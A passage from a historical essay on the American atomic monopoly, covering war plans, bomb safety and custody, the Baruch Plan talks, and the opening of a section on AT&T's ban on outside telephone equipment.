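The plans became more detailed as the stockpile grew, but they remained plans for a war that another country would start. A plan of May 1948 called for dropping fifty bombs on twenty Soviet cities if war broke out. Truman asked for an alternative that used no atomic bombs, since an international agreement might outlaw them and the public might not accept their use. In June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, told the planners to keep preparing for atomic war. A policy paper that Truman endorsed in September required the armed forces to be ready to use the bomb but left the decision to the president.

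The military itself doubted that atomic bombs alone would defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Air Force General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. The committee did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. Later that month the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for far more bombs than the Commission's plants could make.

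Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country it did not trust to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Preventive war would have been an extreme form of exclusion.

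An American attack on the Soviet atomic plants was hardly practical in the first years. The United States had few bombs and only about thirty aircraft equipped to drop them in early 1948, and it did not know where all the plants were. An attack might also have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe, where the United States and its allies had too few troops to stop it.

By 1950 the United States had more bombs, but the Soviet Union had some too, and Truman still opposed preventive war. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that August that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, the administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for talking to a reporter about bombing Soviet atomic sites. Truman said on the radio that Americans did not believe in preventive war.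 His moral objection seems to have been sincere, but during the monopoly he never had to weigh it against an attack that looked likely to succeed.

### A deliberate buildup or a neglected programme

The record supports two accounts of the monopoly. In one, the United States set out to build as large an arsenal as it could. The Air Forces' request of September 1945, the Commission's priorities and the money spent on weapons all fit this account. In the other, the country let the programme decay after the war and revived it only when relations with the Soviet Union broke down. The president's stock of seven unassembled bombs supports this second account, because a government determined to build a large arsenal would not have left him with so little.

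The second account is more convincing for 1945 and 1946. The Army had demobilised, Congress spent much of 1946 arguing over who should run atomic energy, and the United States was offering to put the technology under international control. Many officers wanted more bombs, but the people who could have rebuilt the plants had left or were waiting for decisions. This was slack in the economists' sense, and it did little harm because no rival had a bomb.

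Cold War crises explain the recovery less well. The Commission set its priorities in March 1947, Truman approved the Sandstone tests that June, and Shugg arrived at Hanford in September, all before the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the Berlin blockade four months later. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad in early 1947, when Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. But the worn-out plants and missing parts described in the Commission's April report would have alarmed a new management anyway. The later crises did make the programme larger. After the Berlin crisis, the Commission decided to add a third plant for enriching uranium at Oak Ridge.

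*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists rivalry among the American armed services first among the forces behind the arms race. It also lists the belief that better weapons would bring security, and an exaggerated idea of what it took to deter a Soviet attack. The first two could drive a buildup even if no other country had the bomb. But Norris is describing the whole Cold War, and the services competed much harder for atomic weapons in the 1950s, when there were enough to share.

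The Soviet Union put pressure on the United States even before it had an atomic bomb. Its army in Europe was much larger than the forces facing it, and atomic bombs were a relatively cheap way for Washington to make up the difference. The United States had an uncontested lead in atomic weapons but not in military power as a whole. It therefore had a reason to build more bombs throughout the monopoly, and would have had one even if the Soviet bomb had taken the twenty years that Groves expected.

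## Safety and custody of atomic bombs during the monopoly and after it

An American atomic bomb in storage in 1949 could not have caused a nuclear explosion by accident, because its core, the ball of plutonium or uranium that belonged at its centre, was in a separate container. By 1961 many American bombs had their cores sealed inside, and some were aboard bombers on airborne alert. Most of the engineering to prevent nuclear accidents came after the monopoly. If the early bombs were already safe, there may have been little to do before then, so the timing is not strong evidence against the idea that a lead gives its holder time for safety.

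### How a bomb could go off by accident

In an implosion bomb such as the one used at Nagasaki, electric detonators set off the explosive around the core at many points at once, so the blast squeezes the core evenly. A fire or a crash would probably set off the explosive at only one point. The blast would then hit the core from one side and break it up, but it might first squeeze the core enough to start a chain reaction, especially if the core was large.

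A bomb is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its explosive at one point gives no significant nuclear yield. American designers eventually adopted the standard that, in such an accident, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the force of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million (Stevens 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*).

Stray electric current is a separate danger. If it reaches the detonators, they all fire together and the bomb explodes as designed, so one-point safety does not help. Removing the core prevents a nuclear explosion in either case, although the conventional explosive can still kill anyone nearby.

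William Stevens spent about thirty years as an engineer at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory responsible for the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons. In his history, he is frank about some of Sandia's failings, but he tells the laboratory's side of many disputes with the armed forces. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtained the history's release, notes that a complete history would need more on how other organisations saw these events.

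### Keeping the core apart

Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains that crews assembled both wartime bombs shortly before each mission on Tinian, the Pacific island the bombers flew from. The Nagasaki bomb therefore took off with its core inside. A green plug kept the electrical circuits from working until someone replaced it with a red one before release.

The Mark 4, which entered the stockpile in 1949, was the first bomb to benefit from postwar improvements and the first for which nuclear safety was a design goal. According to Stevens, the crew took off with the core stored a safe distance from the explosive, then spent about 30 minutes in flight putting it in place in the bomb bay. A crash on take-off might set off the explosive but would produce no nuclear yield. The designers did this work during the monopoly, and Stevens mentions no accident or outside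 order that prompted it. It is the best evidence from this case that a leader will look after safety unprompted.

This protection ended once the core was inserted. Los Alamos later calculated that some bombs of this kind were not one-point safe when assembled, with a considerably higher chance of a nuclear yield than later rules would allow. A bomber that crashed with the core inserted, perhaps before leaving friendly territory, could have caused a nuclear explosion.

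The United States also gave up very little by choosing, for safety, to have crews insert the core in flight. The early bombs ran on wet batteries, which technicians had to charge before a mission and which lasted less than a month once installed. Charging them took longer than any other step in preparing a bomb, so leaving out the core didn't delay a mission, and the crew could insert it on a flight that would last for hours anyway. The armed forces accepted such slow preparation because they expected much longer warning of an enemy attack.

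The designers worried more about duds than about accidental explosions. Los Alamos had so little plutonium and uranium that it wanted fewer than one bomb in 50,000 to fall short of its full yield. When material became more plentiful in the early 1950s, a committee relaxed the goal to one in 100. The earliest numerical limits Stevens reports for the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion came with the sealed weapons of the mid-1950s, and ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000. Before then, he writes, nuclear safety in peacetime was "not a consideration", because keeping the core apart from the rest of the bomb protected completely against everything except deliberate misuse.

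### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The people who worked on bare cores had no such protection. Physicists at Los Alamos brought a core close to a chain reaction by hand, surrounding it with materials that reflect neutrons back into it. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a heavy metal brick onto a plutonium core. The core began to sustain a chain reaction, and he died of radiation sickness the following month. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, with only a screwdriver holding the shell open, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later.

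Los Alamos changed to remote handling only after the second death, although it had time to do so sooner. When Daghlian had his accident, Japan had already announced its surrender and no other country was close to a bomb. The laboratory was busy preparing for the tests at Bikini, but no rival was pressing it to continue the experiments by hand for another nine months.

### Who held the bombs

The United States did more to control the bombs during its monopoly. Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help run the atomic programme, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act let the president order the Commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces.

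The military began asking for custody of the bombs almost at once. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), covers the dispute from the Pentagon's side. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The objection was reasonable in 1947 but weakened as the Army trained more people. According to *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997* (2002), by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, General Groves had already begun forming a special engineer battalion in 1946 to replace the civilians who were leaving bomb assembly.

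The argument over custody reached Truman on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade. Wellerstein (2025) describes the meeting in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, relying largely on Lilienthal's diary. Forrestal said that divided possession could cause confusion and delay during a surprise attack, and that soldiers had to be familiar with a weapon they might have to use. He also wanted to spread the bombs among different bases, and thought that military experience with them would improve future designs. Lilienthal replied that only the Commission had the expertise to handle the bombs safely, and that the larger issue was civilian control.

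Truman turned Forrestal down. The Berlin crisis, which the military saw as a reason to hand over the bombs, seems to have made him more cautious, and he ended the meeting by saying that it was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around". In a letter that reached Forrestal in August, he gave four reasons: public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world. Truman was mainly concerned with who might use the bomb, and accidents were at most a small part of his reasoning. He had told the Commission that he never wanted to order the bomb's use again.

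Who could order an attack was a separate question from custody. In May 1948 Royall had asked for a policy on this, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might be able to authorise an attack themselves. The National Security Council answered that September with NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which left the decision to the president. It also advised against deciding beforehand whether or when to use the bomb, partly so that the Soviet government would never have grounds to think the United States might hold back. Wellerstein calls NSC-30 the first official document to establish the president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons.

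Civilian custody of the bombs was more limited in practice than in law. In 1950, the Commission had eleven employees at one storage site, code-named Baker, while the armed forces had about 500 people there, who inspected and maintained the bombs under the Commission's supervision. But the Commission still held the cores, and it did not permanently give up any of them until after the Soviet test.

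| Date | What passed into military custody |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without cores, for training and for storage in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers |
| 1951 | The first cores, for a small number of bombs on Guam |
| 1952 | In principle, all bombs overseas and as many at home as readiness required |
| 1953 | Cores to match the bombs already on ships and at overseas bases where the United States could act alone |
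| 1959 | All weapons dispersed to military bases and ships, including the most powerful |
| 1966–67 | The remaining reserve |

The transfers to the military began in the weeks before the Korean War and grew with the demand for readiness. During a practice alert in June 1955, there were serious delays in handing over the Commission's weapons, and the following spring President Eisenhower approved automatic transfer in an emergency. From 1956 the Commission let military officers act as its custodians on ships and aircraft. Civilian custody lasted through the monopoly largely because the armed forces could safely wait for the bombs, and keeping the cores apart had few drawbacks for the same reason.

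### Sealed weapons on alert

In the mid-1950s, designers began to seal the core inside the explosive at the factory. Sealed weapons made better use of scarce plutonium and uranium and needed less maintenance. A new kind of battery stayed inert for years and gave full power as soon as an electrical pulse set it off. Engineers called these weapons "wooden bombs" because in theory they needed no more care than a piece of wood. But each one contained everything it needed to explode, including its source of power, and civilians could no longer keep the core separate from the rest of the bomb.

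The Air Force had begun to give up the old protection even before these weapons arrived. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, began keeping some of them fuelled and loaded around the clock. Their bombs had separate cores, but each core sat in a mechanism inside the bomb that could push it into place. Stevens writes that these bombs did not meet the peacetime safety standard, and that the Commission learned of the practice only when heat from the cores caused technical trouble.

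Electrical safety was also poor. As an Army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens watched technicians practise assembling an atomic artillery warhead. One of them noticed that battery power had come on too early and pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe, but this fired the detonators. The practice warhead contained no live explosive, but a real one would have killed everyone in the bunker.

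In 1954 Delfred Olson, an engineer at Sandia, reported problems with a switch that was meant to keep a new bomb's high-voltage power away from its detonators. Robert Poole, the vice president in charge of development, told him that missing the production deadline was unacceptable. Stevens took this to mean that Poole would accept a less safe switch instead. Olson's team repaired the fault in time, so nobody had to choose between the deadline and a safer switch. The pressure of an arms race worked against safety here, much as the race models would predict.

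### The response after 1957

The first organised response came from Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, who understood the designs. He visited Sandia in early 1957, worried about one of the first sealed warheads, which fighter aircraft were going to carry on air-defence missiles. A board under Navy Captain William Klee met that February, examined fourteen weapon projects and made eighteen recommendations by the end of March. Some people at Sandia accused the board of "nit-picking", but the laboratory spent a year working on its answer.

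The Air Force set up a permanent safety study group within two months of the board's report, and the group completed thirteen studies in its first year. In 1960 the Defense Department required similar studies for every nuclear weapon system, with safety rules that the president had to approve. The stated goal was maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". Stevens believes this wording favoured safety, though it also allowed the armed forces to argue that a precaution would make a weapon too slow.

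Engineers also added switches that closed only when they sensed the motion of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile. They called these devices "goofproofers", a name the Air Force disliked. However, a falling bomb undergoes much the same motion whether the crew has dropped it on purpose or the aircraft has broken up.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out, each about 190 times as powerful as the one used at Nagasaki. One broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down by parachute and went through much of its normal arming sequence on the way. Sandia's investigators concluded that it did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe".

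Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident. The modification came out of the work that followed the Klee board. Kits for installing it were on their way to the Air Force when the B-52 crashed, almost four years after the board's report. The Air Force then took all bombs of that type out of service until it had modified them. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the armed forces installed such improvements on time.

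The United States adopted coded locks, or permissive action links, after members of Congress who visited Europe in December 1960 found that it had only weak control over some of its weapons on allied bases. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, their adviser on the trip, saw that a coded switch from Sandia could prevent anyone from using a weapon without the code. The first locks reached Air Force units in 1961, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The locks were a form of control, and they partly replaced the protection that separate custody of the core had once given. Sandia kept them apart from its safety devices because a safety switch should block the detonators until the weapon is on its way to the target, while a coded lock has to open soon after the order arrives.

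Safer designs took longer to develop. Donnell writes that engineers had relied on untested assumptions, for example that soldered joints would come apart in a fire or that a short circuit would turn the bomb into a dud. Further accidents showed how complicated the conditions could be. In 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of all five weapons burned. Tests on wiring and circuit boards then showed that damaged parts could carry current towards the detonators in unpredictable ways.

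After B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material both times, Sandia set up a department for the safety of weapon designs and studied how to build a "super-safe" bomb. The approach that came out of this work has two main parts:

- **Strong links** are switches in a barrier around the parts that set off the explosion. They let power through only after receiving a particular pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
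- **Weak links** are parts that the bomb cannot explode without. They fail early in a fire or a crash, so the bomb is already dead by the time the barrier gives way.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set numerical standards for the risk of premature detonation. According to Donnell, the chance of a nuclear explosion must now be no more than one in a million in an accident and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions.

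Even then, readiness often took priority over safety. The first bomb with the new safety equipment, the B61-5, had a switch that needed a special signal, which the ageing F-4 fighter could not send in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal as late as possible. Instead, the Air Force bypassed the switch when it loaded the bombs and kept them on alert without one of their two main safeguards. When Sandia warned in 1974 that seven older types of air-delivered weapon needed replacement or repair, the Pentagon and the Commission mostly delayed.

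### Whether the early bombs needed more safety work

Most safety engineering on the bombs came after the monopoly, with the Mark 4's separate core as the main exception. The later work dealt mostly with dangers that the early bombs did not have. An engineer in 1947 had no reason to design a strong link for a bomb whose core was in another container. The monopoly's record is good for stored bombs. The number of safety projects is a poor measure of how safe the bombs were, since the United States did far more safety engineering in 1961 than in 1949 even though its bombs were more dangerous in 1961.

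That defence does not apply to a Mark 4 with its core inserted. Designers in the 1940s may not have been able to calculate what would happen if its explosive detonated at a single point, but Stevens gives no sign that they treated this as an urgent problem. The accidents with bare cores are harder to excuse, because the danger was obvious after the first death.

The arms race made sealed weapons on alert more attractive, since a Soviet attack might now come with little warning. But a government seeking more bombs from the same amount of plutonium would have wanted sealed cores even without a rival, so a longer monopoly might have produced the same weapons later and with less haste.

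Quarles's board shows that officials could take up safety during an arms race and before a disaster, although it did not meet until the new weapons were already in production. We cannot know what the United States would have done with sealed weapons and no rival, because its monopoly ended before it had sealed weapons.

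## The Baruch Plan and the offer to give up the atomic monopoly

In June 1946 the United States offered to dispose of its atomic bombs and hand over its production plants to an international authority if other countries accepted the same rules. This offer, the Baruch Plan, was the most ambitious attempt at international control during the American monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the United Nations suspended its talks on atomic control in November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

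The US government had committed itself to some form of international control within months of Hiroshima. In November 1945, Truman and the leaders of Britain and Canada declared that no single country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons, and they proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946. Its members were the eleven countries on the Security Council plus Canada.

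### Why inspection was not enough

The American delegate to the new commission would need a plan, so a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by Lilienthal, to write one. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits Oppenheimer with most of the thinking. The consultants finished what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after about seven weeks of nearly full-time work.

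In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the most common idea at the time, banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. They unanimously concluded that this would fail. A country needs much the same mines, plants and reactors for atomic power as for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended to do with the material.

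The inspectors' task would also be enormous. One type of uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, and they would have to keep track of scientists and probably students as well as meters and accounts. The consultants doubted that able people would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith in other countries' factories. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, because they could not search intelligently for a plant that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

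The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If an international body owned all the uranium mines, anyone else who opened one would be breaking the rules, whatever they said the uranium was for, so inspectors would only have to find the mine. This was possible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants believed that rich deposits occurred in only a few kinds of geological formation.

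### What the Authority would own

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning either into a weapon. Uranium mining was dangerous by this test, even though it is only an early step toward a bomb.

A new Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the mines and run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It would also own the material they produced. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, and it would need to do so to recognise new ways of making them.

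Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. Under licence, they could also generate electricity with "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that was supposed to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

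The Authority would have no army able to defend its plants, so it would spread them among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could do the same, and the first would gain little.

Some of the technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, noted that nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice, and that prospectors had since found uranium in unexpected places. An Authority set up in 1947 would probably have needed more inspectors than the consultants hoped.

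### The order in which the United States would give things up

A letter from Acheson's committee, published with the report, outlined how the United States might release its secrets and facilities.

| Stage | Information released | What the Authority would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Theory needed to judge the plan | Nothing |
| Creation of the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Raw materials |
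| Start of industrial production | Practical knowledge of the plants | Production plants |
| Last stage | How to build a bomb | Work on explosives |

The committee thought that the first release of information might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The committee and the consultants thought the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but they left the date to the government.

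According to Wu, the consultants did not want to include a section on stages because they feared it would imply distrust of other countries, but Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, one of its members, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the bomb all at once would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Groves, also on the committee, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible. Groves and Bush disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last, but both wanted to keep its advantages during the transition.

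Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed partway through, because it would still have plants on its own soil. The terms were less favourable to the Soviet Union, which would have to admit foreign geologists in the first stage, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later, unspecified stage.

### What Bernard Baruch changed

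Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to several presidents, to present the American plan. Congress was nervous about giving away atomic secrets and trusted Baruch to protect them. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a plan others had written. The consultants declined to stay on as his advisers because they wanted to be free to criticise him.

Baruch thought the consultants' plan gave a warning of violations but did too little to stop them. His speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) called for penalties as immediate and certain as possible for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. The five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could normally veto such penalties, but his proposal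 barred them from using the veto to protect a violator.

Baruch also weakened the consultants' proposal on mines after mining companies objected. The Authority would have "dominion" over uranium deposits, a vaguer term that could leave the mines in national or private hands. He said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after countries had agreed on a control system, put it into effect and set punishments for breaking its rules.

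Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they thought were politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal accepted that the plan was only a warning system, but he and Acheson argued that complete security was impossible. They had a good case, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably mean going to war with it, and abolishing the veto would not make that war easier to win.

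The United States had supported the veto when the United Nations was founded, so that other countries could not send its forces to war without its consent. It was now asking the Soviet Union to give up similar protection on atomic matters. Truman nevertheless accepted Baruch's changes, and he endorsed all the provisions of the plan at a press conference on 20 June (Truman Library, 1946).

### The Soviet reply and the vote

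Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. Countries would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. They would then discuss how to verify compliance, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore lose its bombs before any system existed to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In July Gromyko said that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

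A committee of scientists studied the technical side of control and reported in the autumn that they saw no scientific reason why effective control should be impossible. The Soviet member called their conclusions hypothetical because the information, most of which had come from the United States, was incomplete.

The Soviet position on inspection then softened, at least in public. David Holloway traces the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov that the delegation seemed to oppose any kind of verification. By the end of the month, Stalin had told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for permanent control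 of atomic energy under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies.

Baruch pressed for a decision anyway. The proposals he submitted on 5 December still barred the permanent members from using the veto to protect a violator, according to the text Gromyko sent to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). On 30 December ten of the twelve countries on the commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, but the vote showed Moscow how few supporters it would have there without a veto. Baruch and his staff then resigned.

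The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, and the delegates argued over what it meant to "destroy" a bomb. The Americans were more concerned about the plutonium or uranium inside, which could be reused in a new bomb. In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not make any country carry it out.

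### What the United States did during the talks

The United States kept making bombs during the talks and did not offer to pause production to make its promises more believable. In October 1946, Baruch asked why the United States alone should disarm to show good will. Its worn-out plants added only a few bombs that year, so it was hardly using the negotiations as cover for a rapid buildup.

The tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, Operation Crossroads, were much more visible. On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb over a fleet of more than ninety target ships. On 25 July the Navy set off another under water. The government had planned the tests before Truman appointed Baruch, to show what atomic bombs would do to warships, and had invited observers from the countries on the UN commission, including the Soviet Union. The timing may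 therefore have been unfortunate rather than a deliberate threat, but the tests were still a poor way to persuade anyone that the United States was preparing to give up the bomb.

The government also became stricter about sharing information. In April 1946 Truman told the British that a wartime promise of cooperation did not oblige the United States to help them build atomic plants. One reason was that the agreement was secret and public talks on international control were about to begin. In July Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any foreign country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Act provided that a treaty on international control would override it. The restrictions shut out allies as well as rivals, and Britain, which had helped develop the bomb, was left to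 build its own plants.

### Whether the offer was sincere

Some historians regard the Baruch Plan as a real offer. The consultants meant their own plan to work, and under it no country would legally have owned atomic weapons or the plants to make them. Officials also had a selfish reason to want an agreement. If other countries were going to build bombs anyway, the United States would be giving up an advantage it expected to lose, in return for protection from a surprise attack.

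But the offer was heavily conditional. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm against it. Given Truman's dislike of the bomb, there is little reason to think he opposed control in principle. But he wanted certainty before disarming, and the consultants had said that no system could provide it.

Other historians suspect that Baruch's version was designed for the Soviet Union to refuse. The strongest evidence is that he insisted on changing the veto against the advice of the people who had written the original plan. A refusal would also have let the United States keep its bombs and blame Moscow. Yet Baruch argued for penalties in private as well as in public, apparently because he thought a treaty without them would give Americans a false sense of security. Wu faults American officials for relying too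 much on their technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed, which seems a better explanation than a plot. They designed the plan to satisfy Congress and make Americans feel safe, and gave much less thought to why Stalin would sign it.

A third view is that Stalin would have rejected any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway argues that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so they needed a reasonable-sounding alternative. They still preferred a simple ban after the Soviet Union had the bomb. Stalin (1951), in *Telegram, I. Stalin to Cde. Malenkov*, told Soviet officials that winning UN support for an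 unconditional ban would be their "most important victory" at that session.

Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin also understood Truman would not give up his. This late recollection leaves open whether Stalin would have behaved differently if he had trusted the American offer. Most of the cables that Holloway discusses date from the autumn of 1946, after Baruch had made his terms public, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered the consultants' original plan.

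Soviet objections, however, went well beyond Baruch's additions. Gromyko called international ownership, the main idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and said the proposed inspections violated national sovereignty. Removing the clause on the veto would have eliminated his easiest argument but not these objections. On this evidence, the American offer was probably sincere within its conditions, and Stalin would probably have refused it even on better terms.

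### Broad support and secret information

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other powerful technologies. They found that an extremely dangerous technology can lead to broad support for radical schemes of international control, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". The votes at the United Nations fit this description. When forty countries endorsed an international monopoly in 1948, everyone knew that the Soviet Union would block it, and few of the forty had atomic plants to give up. The Soviet Union called for a total ban while working on its own bomb.

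Zaidi and Dafoe also concluded that secrecy would probably play an important part in such efforts. Secrecy was a problem from the start of these talks. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the other delegates needed to know enough to be sure the United States was not withholding anything important. But every technical detail that made the plan more convincing might also help someone build a bomb. The United States did not even publish the size of its stockpile, so other countries could not have known whether it had disposed of every bomb. The Soviet government was hiding its own programme, which gave it still more reason to avoid inspectors.

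Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single international monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch's Authority. The comparison is useful, but the agency had an easier task because it did not have to persuade the United States or the Soviet Union to give up its weapons.

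### Whether the monopoly helped

Because of its monopoly, only the United States could offer to dispose of its atomic bombs, and only it knew enough in 1946 to design a detailed system of control. The monopoly also gave American officials time to think before they faced an atomic rival. They used some of that time well, since the consultants began work within six months of Hiroshima, without an accident or a Soviet bomb forcing the government to act.

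The American monopoly made it hard to arrange a fair exchange. The United States could destroy its bombs, but its scientists would still know how to make them, so if the treaty broke down it could rearm sooner than a country that had never built one. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory to inspection while it was behind. Gromyko's plan reversed the risk by asking the United States to disarm first. Neither government was willing to make the first large concession.

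The United States also kept its monopoly as long as the talks produced no agreement, so officials who expected the monopoly to last for many years had little reason to improve the offer. Waiting was a mistake if they wanted an agreement, because each year of Soviet progress made the American promise less valuable. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by the time the delay began to hurt the United States.

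In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements in Moscow that limited their strategic nuclear weapons. Both then had large arsenals, so each could give something up and check roughly what it was getting in return. This equality meant that neither had to accept permanent inferiority while the other promised to disarm later. The agreements also succeeded because satellites had made checking much easier and because limits on large arsenals required far less of either side than complete disarmament.

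This history weakens Aschenbrenner's use of the nonproliferation regime as a precedent for a deal with China. The regime came after the American monopoly had ended, and it let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. During its monopoly, the United States made a more generous offer to its main rival and could not get it accepted.

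## AT&T's claim that outside equipment would harm the telephone network

AT&T's lead lasted far longer than the atomic monopoly, and the government approved it. For most of the twentieth century the company barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied to their telephones, saying that such equipment could injure its workers and spoil other people's calls. In 1970 a panel of engineers agreed that the dangers were real but described a way to prevent them without a ban. By the end of the decade Americans could plug in any equipment that met published limits.

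### A monopoly under regulation

AT&T grew out of the company that owned Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents. When the patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent telephone companies started up. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, facing an antitrust case, it promised to connect the independents and to stop buying competitors without permission. Its president, Theodore Vail, wanted a single national system and accepted regulation in exchange for it.

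In 1934 Congress put interstate telephone service under the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Each company had to file a list of its prices and conditions, called a tariff, which bound customers much as a law would. The FCC could strike down any condition that was not "just and reasonable".

AT&T prohibited any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device not furnished by the Telephone Company", which it called a foreign attachment. Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, traces this rule to customer contracts of 1899 and state tariffs from 1913, before the FCC existed. A customer who refused to remove a foreign attachment could lose telephone service.

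AT&T made nearly all its telephones through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and rented them out. Under rate-of-return regulation, each telephone it owned added to the profit it could make. The rule against outside equipment therefore protected this business as well as the network. That is a reason to check AT&T's safety argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument was wrong.

### How outside equipment could do harm

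The engineers' panel explained the technical dangers in a chapter of its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*. The most serious was electric shock. Telephone workers handled cables barehanded because the wires, up to 2,700 pairs in a single cable, were too fine to splice in rubber gloves. A badly made device could let 110-volt household current onto a customer's line and kill someone working on the cable. The safety devices already on telephone lines usually did not respond to a voltage that low.

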